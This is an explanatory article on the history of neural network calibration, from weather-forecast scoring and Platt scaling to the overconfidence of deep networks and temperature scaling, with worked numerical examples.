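# The history of neural network calibration, from deep classifiers to language models

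## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

A model is calibrated when its confidence in its predictions matches how often they are right. The idea comes from forecasting. If it rains on 70% of the days for which a weather service forecast a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts are calibrated. If it rains on only 40% of those days, the forecasts were too high. Machine-learning researchers apply the same test to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and more recently to language models, which produce text.

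The test matters wherever someone acts on a prediction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car, which should lean on its other sensors when the network that detects pedestrians has low confidence, and of automated diagnosis, where a low-confidence case should go to a human doctor. Neural networks have a mixed record here. Researchers found the small networks of the early 2000s well calibrated, the image classifiers of the mid-2010s poorly calibrated, and many newer image and language models surprisingly good again, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) recount in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*

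### Where the confidence comes from

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw number per category. Researchers call these numbers logits. A logit can be positive or negative and of any size, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the total:

softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns a classifier's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The results are all positive and sum to 1. Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so softmax gives 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. The prediction is "cat", and the usual measure of confidence is the largest probability, 0.67.

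Nothing in this arithmetic ties the 0.67 to how often such predictions are right. Double the logits to 4, 2 and 0 and the prediction is still "cat", but the confidence rises to 0.87. Two networks can therefore agree on every photograph, and have exactly the same accuracy, while their confidences differ widely. (Temperature scaling, a common repair, makes use of this by dividing all the logits by one fitted number.)

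### The definition and how to measure departures from it

Write Y for the true category, Ŷ for the predicted one and P̂ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A model is calibrated if, among its predictions with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. For example, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if its average confidence is lower.

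Calibration is defined over groups of predictions, so one wrong answer at 0.8 confidence is not evidence of bad calibration, since one in five such answers should be wrong. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the confidence is right for each prediction. Suppose a network assigns 0.8 confidence to a group of photographs, half of them easy ones that it always gets right and half blurry ones that it gets right 60% of the time. Its accuracy on the group is 80%, so its confidence is calibrated, but 0.8 is too low for the easy photographs and too high for the blurry ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats calibration as necessary but not sufficient for truthful confidence.

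Confidence varies continuously, so two predictions hardly ever share exactly the same value, and researchers cannot measure accuracy at each one. They instead sort predictions into bins, such as everything above 0.8 and up to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, and a large gap may come from only a few cases, which is why careful papers print a histogram of the confidences beside it.

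The expected calibration error, or ECE, compresses the diagram into one number. With n predictions in all, nₘ of them in bin Bₘ, and acc and conf for a bin's accuracy and average confidence,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 85% of those are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.60, and 60% of those are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions, so it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

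Using separate bins keeps overconfidence in one from canceling out underconfidence in another. Suppose the 400 less confident answers had been right 75% of the time instead of 60%. Average confidence and accuracy over all 1,000 predictions would then both be 0.81, but the ECE would be 0.12, twice as high as before. Because the ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also changes with the number of bins, and researchers have argued at length over how best to estimate it.

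### What calibration leaves out

Calibration is a different property from accuracy. The model in the first version of the example is right 75% of the time whatever confidences it assigns to its answers, so its accuracy doesn't show whether those confidences are calibrated. A calibrated model can also be right only 55% of the time, provided its confidences average 0.55.

Calibration also differs from discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call a model perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Yet its confidence is useless for finding the 30% of answers that are wrong. Similarly, a weather forecast that repeats the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't help people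 decide whether to take an umbrella today. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that such forecasts often lack sharpness, meaning that the probabilities are not concentrated enough on particular outcomes.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level, which is what the model with the constant 0.7 scores. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model could score 1 with all its confidences between 0.98 and 0.99, even if its accuracy were far lower.

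Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and attaches 0.9 to every answer is calibrated, but it doesn't flag its mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense motivate calibration by comparing two models with that same accuracy, the better of which does flag its mistakes. The better model therefore has discrimination as well as calibration.

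### Scores that combine the two

A measure that captures both properties is older than the neural networks. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a way to grade weather forecasters that would not tempt them to say something other than what they believed. His answer, now known as the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. For right-or-wrong predictions with confidence pᵢ, and with yᵢ equal to 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, the form in common use is

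Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The Brier score runs from 0, the best, to 1. Brier himself summed over all the categories, both rain and no rain, so his scale runs to 2. In one of his examples, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another would have done best by forecasting 30% every time, for a score of 0.42. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

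The other common score is log loss, also known as negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A prediction made with 95% confidence has a log loss of 0.05 if it is right and 3.0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence has an infinite log loss, whereas the highest possible Brier score is 1.

The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², and its slope as q changes is 2(q − p). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at q = p. For log loss the slope is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)),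 which changes sign at the same place.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without the square. With a true chance of 0.7, an honest forecast would have an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1.0 would have one of only 0.30, so exaggerating would improve the score. ECE is not proper either. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer, which requires no information about the individual cases.

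The model from the worked example, with two variants, shows how the measures part company.

| Confidence on the 600 and on the 400 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.60 (the original) | 0.06 | 0.1785 | 0.66 |
| 0.85 and 0.60 (corrected) | 0 | 0.1725 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 on everything | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |

Correcting the overconfident bin improves the Brier score by 0.006 and doesn't change the AUROC. The constant model has a perfect ECE but a worse Brier score than even the miscalibrated original. Statisticians can split any proper score into a calibration part and a discrimination part, and the constant model loses more on discrimination than it gains on calibration.

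Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, conclude from this that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful. They argue that researchers should compare systems by proper scores alone and keep calibration measures for diagnosis during development. Their case is strongest when someone has to choose between systems and can still adjust the chosen one, because a distorted scale is easy to correct. Lost information is harder to recover. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that once a model has reduced its input to a single score, no later adjustment of that score can restore the information discarded. Ferrer and Ramos's argument is weaker for a person who reads "90% sure" on a screen and cannot adjust it. That person needs such answers to be right about 90% of the time, and a proper score doesn't show whether they are,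 because it combines calibration with discrimination.

### Why training should produce calibration

Developers also minimise log loss when they train most classifiers. The loss on each training example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct category, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. The expected loss is lowest only at the true probabilities, which are calibrated, so a network trained until its loss is as low as possible should end up calibrated without any extra effort.

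The theory has two gaps. One is that the model may be unable to represent the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, a simple classifier that can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. They take two equally common classes, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the classes overlap and the true probability is always one half, but the fitted curve rises steadily, so its probabilities there are mostly wrong. A model that answered 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but training still produces the curve because it has a lower loss.

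A model can be calibrated without reaching the minimum possible loss. Suppose a network assigns 0.9 confidence to a large group of inputs, of which only 80% belong to the predicted class. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 would lower the expected loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such remapping of its outputs can lower a strictly proper loss. Logistic regression cannot remap its outputs this way. A deep network could do so with a few more layers, so a well-trained one has probably already made these improvements, though this inference is unproven for real networks.

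The other gap arises because training lowers the loss on examples the network has seen, whereas calibration concerns new ones. With a very large training set, the loss on seen examples nearly equals the loss on new ones. But when the training set is small, a flexible network can classify every training example correctly and then keep lowering its training loss by pushing its probabilities towards 1, even if this makes it overconfident on new inputs.

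### Language models

A language model is a classifier with a very large number of categories, one for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and at each step softmax gives every token a probability. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a text, using the log loss on the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. The argument from log loss applies to a base model, but only to the chance that a certain token comes next in text like the training text, which is not quite the chance that an answer is true. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by post-training. They train it further on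 example answers, and often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is adjusted towards answers with a high predicted rating. This rating is not a proper score for the model's probabilities, so there is no theoretical guarantee that the model will stay calibrated.

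## How were classifier probabilities calibrated before deep learning?

Weather forecasters compared their probabilities with outcomes decades before anyone did so for neural networks. In the 1950 paper that introduced the Brier score, Brier also printed a table of 85 rain forecasts. He grouped them into five classes by stated probability and gave the share of forecasts in each class that were followed by rain. The shares ranged from 7% to 50%, so it rained at most half the time even when the stated probability was 80% or more. Brier advised that the forecaster "should modify or adjust his scale", which is the idea behind later correction methods. Some of his colleagues at the US Weather Bureau disliked the score, which he attributed partly to disillusionment at how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence.

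### Splitting the score

By the early 1980s probability forecasting was well established among American meteorologists, and statisticians had begun to ask how to compare two forecasters. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe a forecaster by two quantities: how often the forecaster states each probability x, and how often rain follows when the forecast is x. Call the frequency of rain ρ. On the days with forecast x, the average squared error is

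ρ(1 − x)² + (1 − ρ)x² = (x − ρ)² + ρ(1 − ρ).

The term (x − ρ)² measures miscalibration, and it is zero when forecast and frequency agree. The term ρ(1 − ρ) doesn't contain x, so it depends only on how the forecaster has sorted the days into groups. It is smallest when each group is all wet or all dry. DeGroot and Fienberg use the term refinement for how well the days are sorted, which is closely related to discrimination. They prove that every strictly proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. In the earlier worked example, miscalibration accounts for the 0.006 that correction removed from the Brier score, and imperfect sorting accounts for the rest of the score.

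Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could imitate B's by adding random noise, without any more information about the weather. Some pairs of calibrated forecasters can't be ranked this way because neither can imitate the other. A strictly proper score can always rank them, but two such scores may rank them differently.

An outsider who knows nothing about weather but has the forecaster's full record can replace each forecast with the frequency of rain that followed it. This reduces the miscalibration term to zero and leaves the refinement term unchanged, so the outsider gets the better score. DeGroot and Fienberg's proof takes the frequencies ρ as known, but in practice someone has to estimate them from a limited number of cases. The correction methods for classifiers differ mainly in how they do this.

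### Neural networks around 1990

In *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, Richard and Lippmann (1991) considered a network with one output per class, trained towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They proved that squared error and cross-entropy are both lowest when each output equals the probability of its class given the input, the same property that makes the Brier score and log loss proper. An output of 0.6 may therefore be exactly right where two classes overlap, and more training wouldn't improve it. They argued that many researchers of the time were mistaken to treat outputs as yes-or-no values that ought to lie near 0 or 1.

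The result requires a lot of training data, a network large enough to represent the true probabilities, and training examples in which each class is as common as it will be in use. Richard and Lippmann tested these requirements on artificial problems with a single input, where they could calculate the true probabilities. With 4,000 examples per class and 24 hidden units (the network's internal processing elements), the outputs followed the true curves closely and added up to about 1, although the training did not require this. The match was worse with only 1,000 examples per class or only 4 hidden units. It was also poor wherever training examples were rare, because errors there add little to the total loss. One type of network gave outputs near zero in those regions regardless of the true probability.

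A mismatch in class frequencies is the easiest violation to correct. If a developer trains a diagnostic network on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, but only 1% of real patients are sick, an output of 0.9 for "sick" is far too high. Richard and Lippmann correct this by dividing each output by the class's share of the training data and multiplying by its real share. This gives 0.018 for sick and 0.198 for healthy. After rescaling the two to sum to 1, the probability of sickness is about 8%.

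John Denker and Yann LeCun, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, were less willing to treat a network's outputs as probabilities. Their network read handwritten digits, and its ten outputs were not guaranteed to be positive or to sum to 1. They had tried building softmax into the training and ran into "numerous difficulties". In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, they instead leave the trained network unchanged and collect statistics on its outputs. They run a "calibration" set of labelled digits, separate from the training and test sets, through the network and treat each digit's ten outputs as a point in ten-dimensional space. For a new image, they look at the points near its own outputs. If nine in ten of those came from 3s and the rest from 5s, the image is a 3 with probability of about 0.9. This would not work on the raw images, which had about 400 input values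 each, because no data set could fill a space of 400 dimensions. Ten dimensions are manageable, provided the outputs keep the information in the image that is relevant to its category.

Denker and LeCun also tried to account for the uncertainty that limited training data leave in a network's weights. They approximated the range of plausible weights by a bell curve around the trained ones, worked out how much each output would vary over that range, and blurred every point accordingly. After what they call "ruthless approximations", they arrived at a softmax with a separate scale factor for each category. The method assumes that the bell curve is a good approximation and that the outputs vary independently. It also needs an overall factor for trust in the training data, which they admit is hard to measure. They did not test whether the resulting probabilities are calibrated. Their separate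 calibration set became standard practice, and all the correction methods that Guo and colleagues review need one.

### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

The best-known correction method came from a classifier that produces no probabilities. A support vector machine, or SVM, separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and gives each input a score whose sign indicates the side of the boundary and whose size indicates the distance from it. Platt (1999) considered training a similar classifier directly for probabilities, but that would have given up the SVM's sparsity, which lets it make predictions from only some of the training examples. He trained an ordinary SVM instead and then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to its scores. With f as the score, the probability of the positive class is

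P(y = 1 | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)).

A sets the steepness of the curve and B shifts it sideways. With A = −2 and B = 0, a score of 1 becomes 0.88, a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of −1 becomes 0.12. Platt scaling picks the A and B with the lowest log loss on held-out examples. If developers reused the training examples, an SVM that had separated them perfectly would lead to a sigmoid that jumps straight from 0 to 1. As a further guard, the fit doesn't aim at exactly 1 and 0. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative examples it aims at (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), so eight of each give targets of 0.9 and 0.1. (Platt's original fitting procedure could run into numerical trouble, which Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, later fixed.)

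A sigmoid is exactly the right curve when the scores of each class follow normal distributions with equal variance. It has only two parameters, so it needs little data to fit, but it can't correct distortions that aren't sigmoid-shaped.

Zadrozny and Elkan proposed histogram binning in 2001. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the method divides the classifier's scores into bins, finds the fraction of held-out cases in each bin that are positive, and uses that fraction as the probability for every later score in the bin. If 200 held-out cases score between 0.7 and 0.8 and 120 of them are positive, every new case in that range gets 0.6. This can correct a distortion of any shape, even one where higher scores go with fewer positives. But the method is coarse. Scores of 0.71 and 0.79 get the same probability, while 0.79 and 0.81 may get very different ones. Someone also has to choose the bins,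 and if there are too many, each holds so few cases that the fractions are mostly noise.

Isotonic regression, which Zadrozny and Elkan applied to classifiers in 2002, determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The usual algorithm sorts the held-out cases by score and starts by using each case's outcome, 1 or 0, as its probability. Wherever a value is not lower than the next one, it merges the two groups of cases and gives them all their average outcome, repeating this until the values rise from each group to the next. For example, if eight cases in order of score have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the 1 in second place merges with the two zeros after it to give ⅓ for all three, the next 1 and 0 merge to give ½, and the final sequence is 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ½, ½, 1, 1.

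Isotonic regression is more flexible than a sigmoid because it can correct any distortion that keeps the cases in the right order. It also overfits more easily. In the example, one negative case at the bottom was enough to produce a probability of exactly 0. Platt scaling preserves the order of the cases (as long as A is negative), and isotonic regression can change it only by creating ties, so neither can fix a classifier that ranks its cases badly.

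### The 2005 comparison

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared ten kinds of classifier on eight two-class problems, including census data, forest cover, handwritten letters, medical records and particle physics. The positive class made up 3% to 53% of cases, depending on the problem. They trained every model on 4,000 cases, fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on another 1,000, and tested on 4,366 to 35,222 more. They tried many settings for each kind of classifier. Their reliability diagrams plot the predicted probability of the positive class against the share of positives.

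| Classifier | Predictions before correction |
|---|---|
| SVMs, boosted trees, boosted stumps | Too far from 0 and 1, with an S-shaped diagram |
| Naive Bayes | Too close to 0 and 1, with an inverted S |
| Neural networks, logistic regression, bagged trees | Close to the diagonal |
| Random forests | Good on some problems, mildly S-shaped on others |
| Single decision trees | Noisy, since a tree changes a lot with its training sample |
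| Memory-based learning | Better after correction, given enough data |

Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, were underconfident. Few of their predictions came near 0 or 1, and cases with a prediction of 0.7 were positive more than 70% of the time. Platt's sigmoid worked well for them, as it did for SVMs. Naive Bayes was overconfident because it treats each attribute as separate evidence. If ten attributes all record the same fact, and that fact doubles the odds of the positive class, naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 1,024. A sigmoid has the wrong shape to correct this distortion, and isotonic regression did better when it had enough data. *Beta calibration* (Kull, Filho and Flach, 2017) later introduced a family of curves that is as easy to fit as a sigmoid and works better for naive Bayes.

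Bagging and random forests average the predictions of many trees, and averaging can itself cause underconfidence. If the right answer for a case is 0, the average is 0 only when every tree predicts 0, and any error pushes it up. DeGroot and Fienberg had already noticed that averaging can spoil calibration. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who is always right and one who always says 30% are both calibrated. The average of their forecasts is 65% on every wet day and 15% on every dry day, which is underconfident.

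Neural networks needed little or no correction. Their points followed the diagonal on seven of the eight problems, and correction helped only a little on the forest cover problem. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that a network with a single sigmoid output is a linear classifier on its hidden units followed by a sigmoid, so it has something like Platt scaling built in. Adding a correction made the networks slightly worse, probably because the correction takes a probability as its input. No sigmoid of a probability matches the diagonal, so the fitted curve pulled good predictions away from 0 and 1.

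The researchers also varied the number of held-out cases from 32 to 8,192. Platt scaling beat isotonic regression below a threshold somewhere between 200 and 1,000 cases, and isotonic regression was as good or better from 1,000 upwards. Neural networks were already well calibrated and gained almost nothing even from the largest sets. After correction, though, boosted trees, random forests and SVMs had the lowest squared error and log loss, because they ranked the cases better to begin with.

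This result later became influential, but it has limits. The reliability diagrams show the best-calibrated model out of many for each problem, which makes every method look better calibrated than it typically was, and they are weak evidence about a network with carelessly chosen settings. The overall comparison is stronger evidence, because the researchers picked models by squared error or log loss and correction still didn't help the networks. All the problems had two classes and at most a couple of hundred input values, and the training sets were small, at 4,000 cases. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) had presented an earlier version to the American Meteorological Society that January, with seven kinds of classifier and 2,000 models per problem, and neural networks were among the best calibrated there too. For the next twelve years there was little reason to expect anything else, which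 is why Guo and colleagues reported their 2017 results on deep networks "with great surprise".

### More classes, and a standard measure

Platt scaling and isotonic regression were both designed for two classes. Zadrozny and Elkan handled more classes by splitting the task into several two-class problems, calibrating each one and combining the results. However, calibration on each two-class problem is a weaker property than calibration across all the classes. DeGroot and Fienberg note that a forecaster can be calibrated for rain against no rain but not when "rain" is divided into light and heavy.

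In 2015, Naeini and colleagues extended histogram binning so that it no longer required choosing a single set of bins. Their method, Bayesian Binning into Quantiles, considers many ways of dividing up the scores, weights each by how well it accounts for the held-out data, and averages the probabilities they give. The method has had less influence than two measures that Guo and colleagues took from the same work. One is the expected calibration error (ECE) in its usual form, with bins of equal width. The other is the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which suits high-risk uses where even one unreliable range of confidence is unacceptable. The maximum calibration error in the earlier worked example is 0.10. Guo and colleagues made ECE their main measure.

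## What did the 2017 study find, and why were deep networks overconfident?

CIFAR-100 is a set of small colour photographs in 100 categories. Guo and colleagues trained two networks on it: LeNet-5, a five-layer design from the 1990s, and ResNet-110, a 110-layer network of a type that was then new. The newer network classified 72% of the test images correctly and the older one 55%. But ResNet-110's average confidence was far above its accuracy, while LeNet-5's was close. The ECE was 16.53% for ResNet-110 and 4.85% for LeNet-5. (An ECE of 0.06 in the earlier worked example is the same as 6%.)

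Both networks were tested on the same images, so the task can't explain the difference. A comparison with the 2005 results would be weaker because those networks had only two classes. The difference also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the ECE was 3.02% for LeNet-5 and 4.6% for ResNet-110.

### How widespread the problem was

The researchers tested 19 combinations of network and dataset and computed every ECE with 15 bins. Six datasets contained images: bird species, car models, the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs). Four contained text: news articles to sort by topic (20 News and Reuters), and film reviews to sort by sentiment into either two or five classes.

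Eleven of the 19 cases had an ECE between 4% and 10%. ResNet-152 on ImageNet, at 5.48%, was typical. The four cases above 10% were the four newer networks on CIFAR-100. One of them, a Wide ResNet, had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%.

The networks trained on SVHN and Reuters were well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.44% and 0.85%. Their error rates were also low, at 1.98% and 2.97%. Confidence can't go above 100%, so a network that is right 98% of the time can be overconfident by at most 2 points on average. Guo and colleagues point out that the ratio of ECE to error on these two datasets is comparable to the ratio on the others. It is 0.22 for SVHN, close to the 0.25 of ResNet-152 on ImageNet, though ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 reaches 0.59. The two exceptions are therefore poor evidence that some deep networks avoid overconfidence. *Expectation consistency for calibration of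 neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) reports an ECE of 2.6% for a less accurate SVHN network, which had an error of 6.8%.

Clarté and colleagues measured eight image networks in all, and all eight were overconfident. The amount varied a lot, though. On CIFAR-100 alone the ECE ran from 5.3% for one design to 19.9% for another, so "deep" is too coarse a description of what goes wrong. (Later researchers found many newer image networks well calibrated.)

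The study's text results are weak evidence about language models because the networks it tested predate the transformer, the architecture of today's language models. For the news articles, the researchers used networks that average a document's word vectors and pass the result through three layers. For the film reviews, they used a network that combines words along each sentence's grammatical tree. They trained these models from scratch on a few thousand documents, and the ECEs outside Reuters were 6% to 8%. The study also assumed that training, validation and test data came from the same distribution, and it didn't measure what happens when they differ.

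### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

To find out what had changed since 2005, Guo and colleagues varied four features of network design and training one at a time.

The researchers first tested the effect of network size. They added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, then fixed the depth at 14 layers and added filters. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image. Larger networks could make fewer errors, but their ECE grew substantially. Even the smallest networks in these experiments were somewhat miscalibrated.

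Batch normalisation rescales the signals between layers during training, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer network improved accuracy slightly but worsened calibration, whatever learning rate the researchers used. They write that it is difficult to pinpoint how batch normalisation affects the final predictions.

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, added to the training loss. It used to be the main defence against overfitting, but the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used a tenth as much as those of earlier years. In a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as weight decay increased, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore use too little for good calibration. The number of layers and filters stayed the same throughout, so in this experiment, unlike the others, network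 size can't account for the change in calibration.

Guo and colleagues say they "cannot claim causality" for any of the four features. They describe capacity and lack of regularisation (measures such as weight decay that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely) as "closely related" to miscalibration. Their evidence is trends in a handful of networks, and these features also tended to change together across the field.

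### Overfitting the log loss

The study attributes overconfidence to the gap, described earlier, between training examples and new ones. A large network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can still lower its log loss on them by raising its confidence. It can do this just by enlarging its weights, which scales up the logits.

Suppose the logits for a training image are 4, 1 and 0, and the first category is correct. The network gives that category a probability of 0.94, and the loss is 0.066. Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 raises the probability to 0.997 and lowers the loss to 0.003. Training minimizes the loss, so it favors the larger logits. The higher confidence is also justified on the training set, since all the predictions there are right. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes this as typical in deep learning, where a network that separates the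 training classes well must make very confident predictions to keep its calibration error on the training set small.

The network gets some new images wrong. Suppose a test image has the same logits, 4, 1 and 0, but belongs to the second category. Doubling the logits raises its loss from 3.07 to 6.00. Doubling therefore adds about 2.9 to the loss on each wrong prediction of this kind, but reduces the loss on each right one by only 0.06. If more than about 2% of such predictions are wrong, the average test loss goes up.

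The researchers saw this happen in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten, and the test error and test loss immediately dropped. Afterwards the test loss climbed again, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. So the network overfitted the log loss while it gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". Over the same period, its predicted probabilities became steadily more concentrated on one category for each image.

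Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that a linear classifier's validation error can keep falling while its validation loss rises, if some linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the training loss, makes the weights grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Meanwhile the direction of the weights settles on the boundary with the widest margin, the same one that a support vector machine finds. The predictions depend only on this direction, so they can keep improving while the growing weights raise the classifier's confidence. If the final boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises without limit.

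The proof covers only linear models and a few special cases of deeper ones, but Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network (the standard design for images) on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Nearly all the accuracy gain came in the first 400 epochs, but the loss kept rising to the end. They advise against using the validation loss to decide when to stop training. Following this advice improves accuracy but produces overconfident networks.

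Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, examined which test examples cause the rise. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked the loss separately for right and wrong predictions. After epoch 150, the average test loss and the ECE both went up. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones, as in the example above. The network was growing more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that weight decay may help calibration because it limits the size of the weights. They also tried stopping training at the epoch with the best validation ECE, which improved the test ECE but gave a significantly higher test error.

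The overfitting account has good support, but it isn't a complete explanation. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when it has far more training examples than weights and the data follow exactly the kind of curve it fits. Such a model cannot memorise its training set. It is overconfident because it estimates its weights from a finite sample, so they point in a slightly wrong direction. Part of each score then reflects noise, and the true probability is closer to one half than the score implies. The gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of examples. Fitting a model doesn't always produce overconfidence, however, as Bai and colleagues also constructed a classifier, with a different curve and a matching loss, that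 is underconfident at some levels. Their overconfidence theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularisation, and it doesn't show how much of ResNet-110's 16.53% calibration error comes from estimating weights on a finite sample and how much from memorising the training set.

### Temperature scaling

If overconfidence comes mostly from logits that are too large, the obvious repair is to shrink them. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

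confidence = maxₖ softmax(z / T)ₖ

Dividing logits of 4, 1 and 0 by T = 1 leaves them unchanged, and the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Dividing them by T = 2 gives logits of 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The top probability falls, but the predicted category stays the same. As T grows, the probabilities approach an even split between the categories, and as T approaches 0, the top probability approaches 1. A T above 1 therefore corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 corrects underconfidence. Clarté and colleagues needed temperatures between 1.07 and 2.14 for their eight networks.

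To choose T, the developer freezes the network and picks the value with the lowest log loss on held-out examples. The problem has one unknown and no false minima, and Guo and colleagues solved it in about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe an apparent paradox in which the log loss that made the network overconfident also corrects it. The usual explanation is that a network with millions of weights can overfit its training set, whereas a single number can hardly overfit thousands of examples the network has never seen. Mattei and Loureiro caution that the explanation is more complicated, since in some theoretical models calibration doesn't simply get worse as the number of weights grows.

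The fitted temperature makes the model's average log loss on the held-out set equal the loss its own probabilities imply. For example, when a calibrated model gives 0.9 to one of two categories, its average log loss on those predictions should be 0.33. An overconfident model's loss would be higher. Clarté and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, which is to choose T so that average confidence equals accuracy. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the fitted temperature was 1.73 and cut the ECE from 14% to 2.6%, while the simpler rule gave a temperature of 1.79 and an ECE of 2.2%.

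Temperature scaling can fail if the held-out set is too small. If the network happens to get every held-out example right, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, so fitting T makes the network completely certain of every prediction. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding values of T below 1 or adding slight regularisation.

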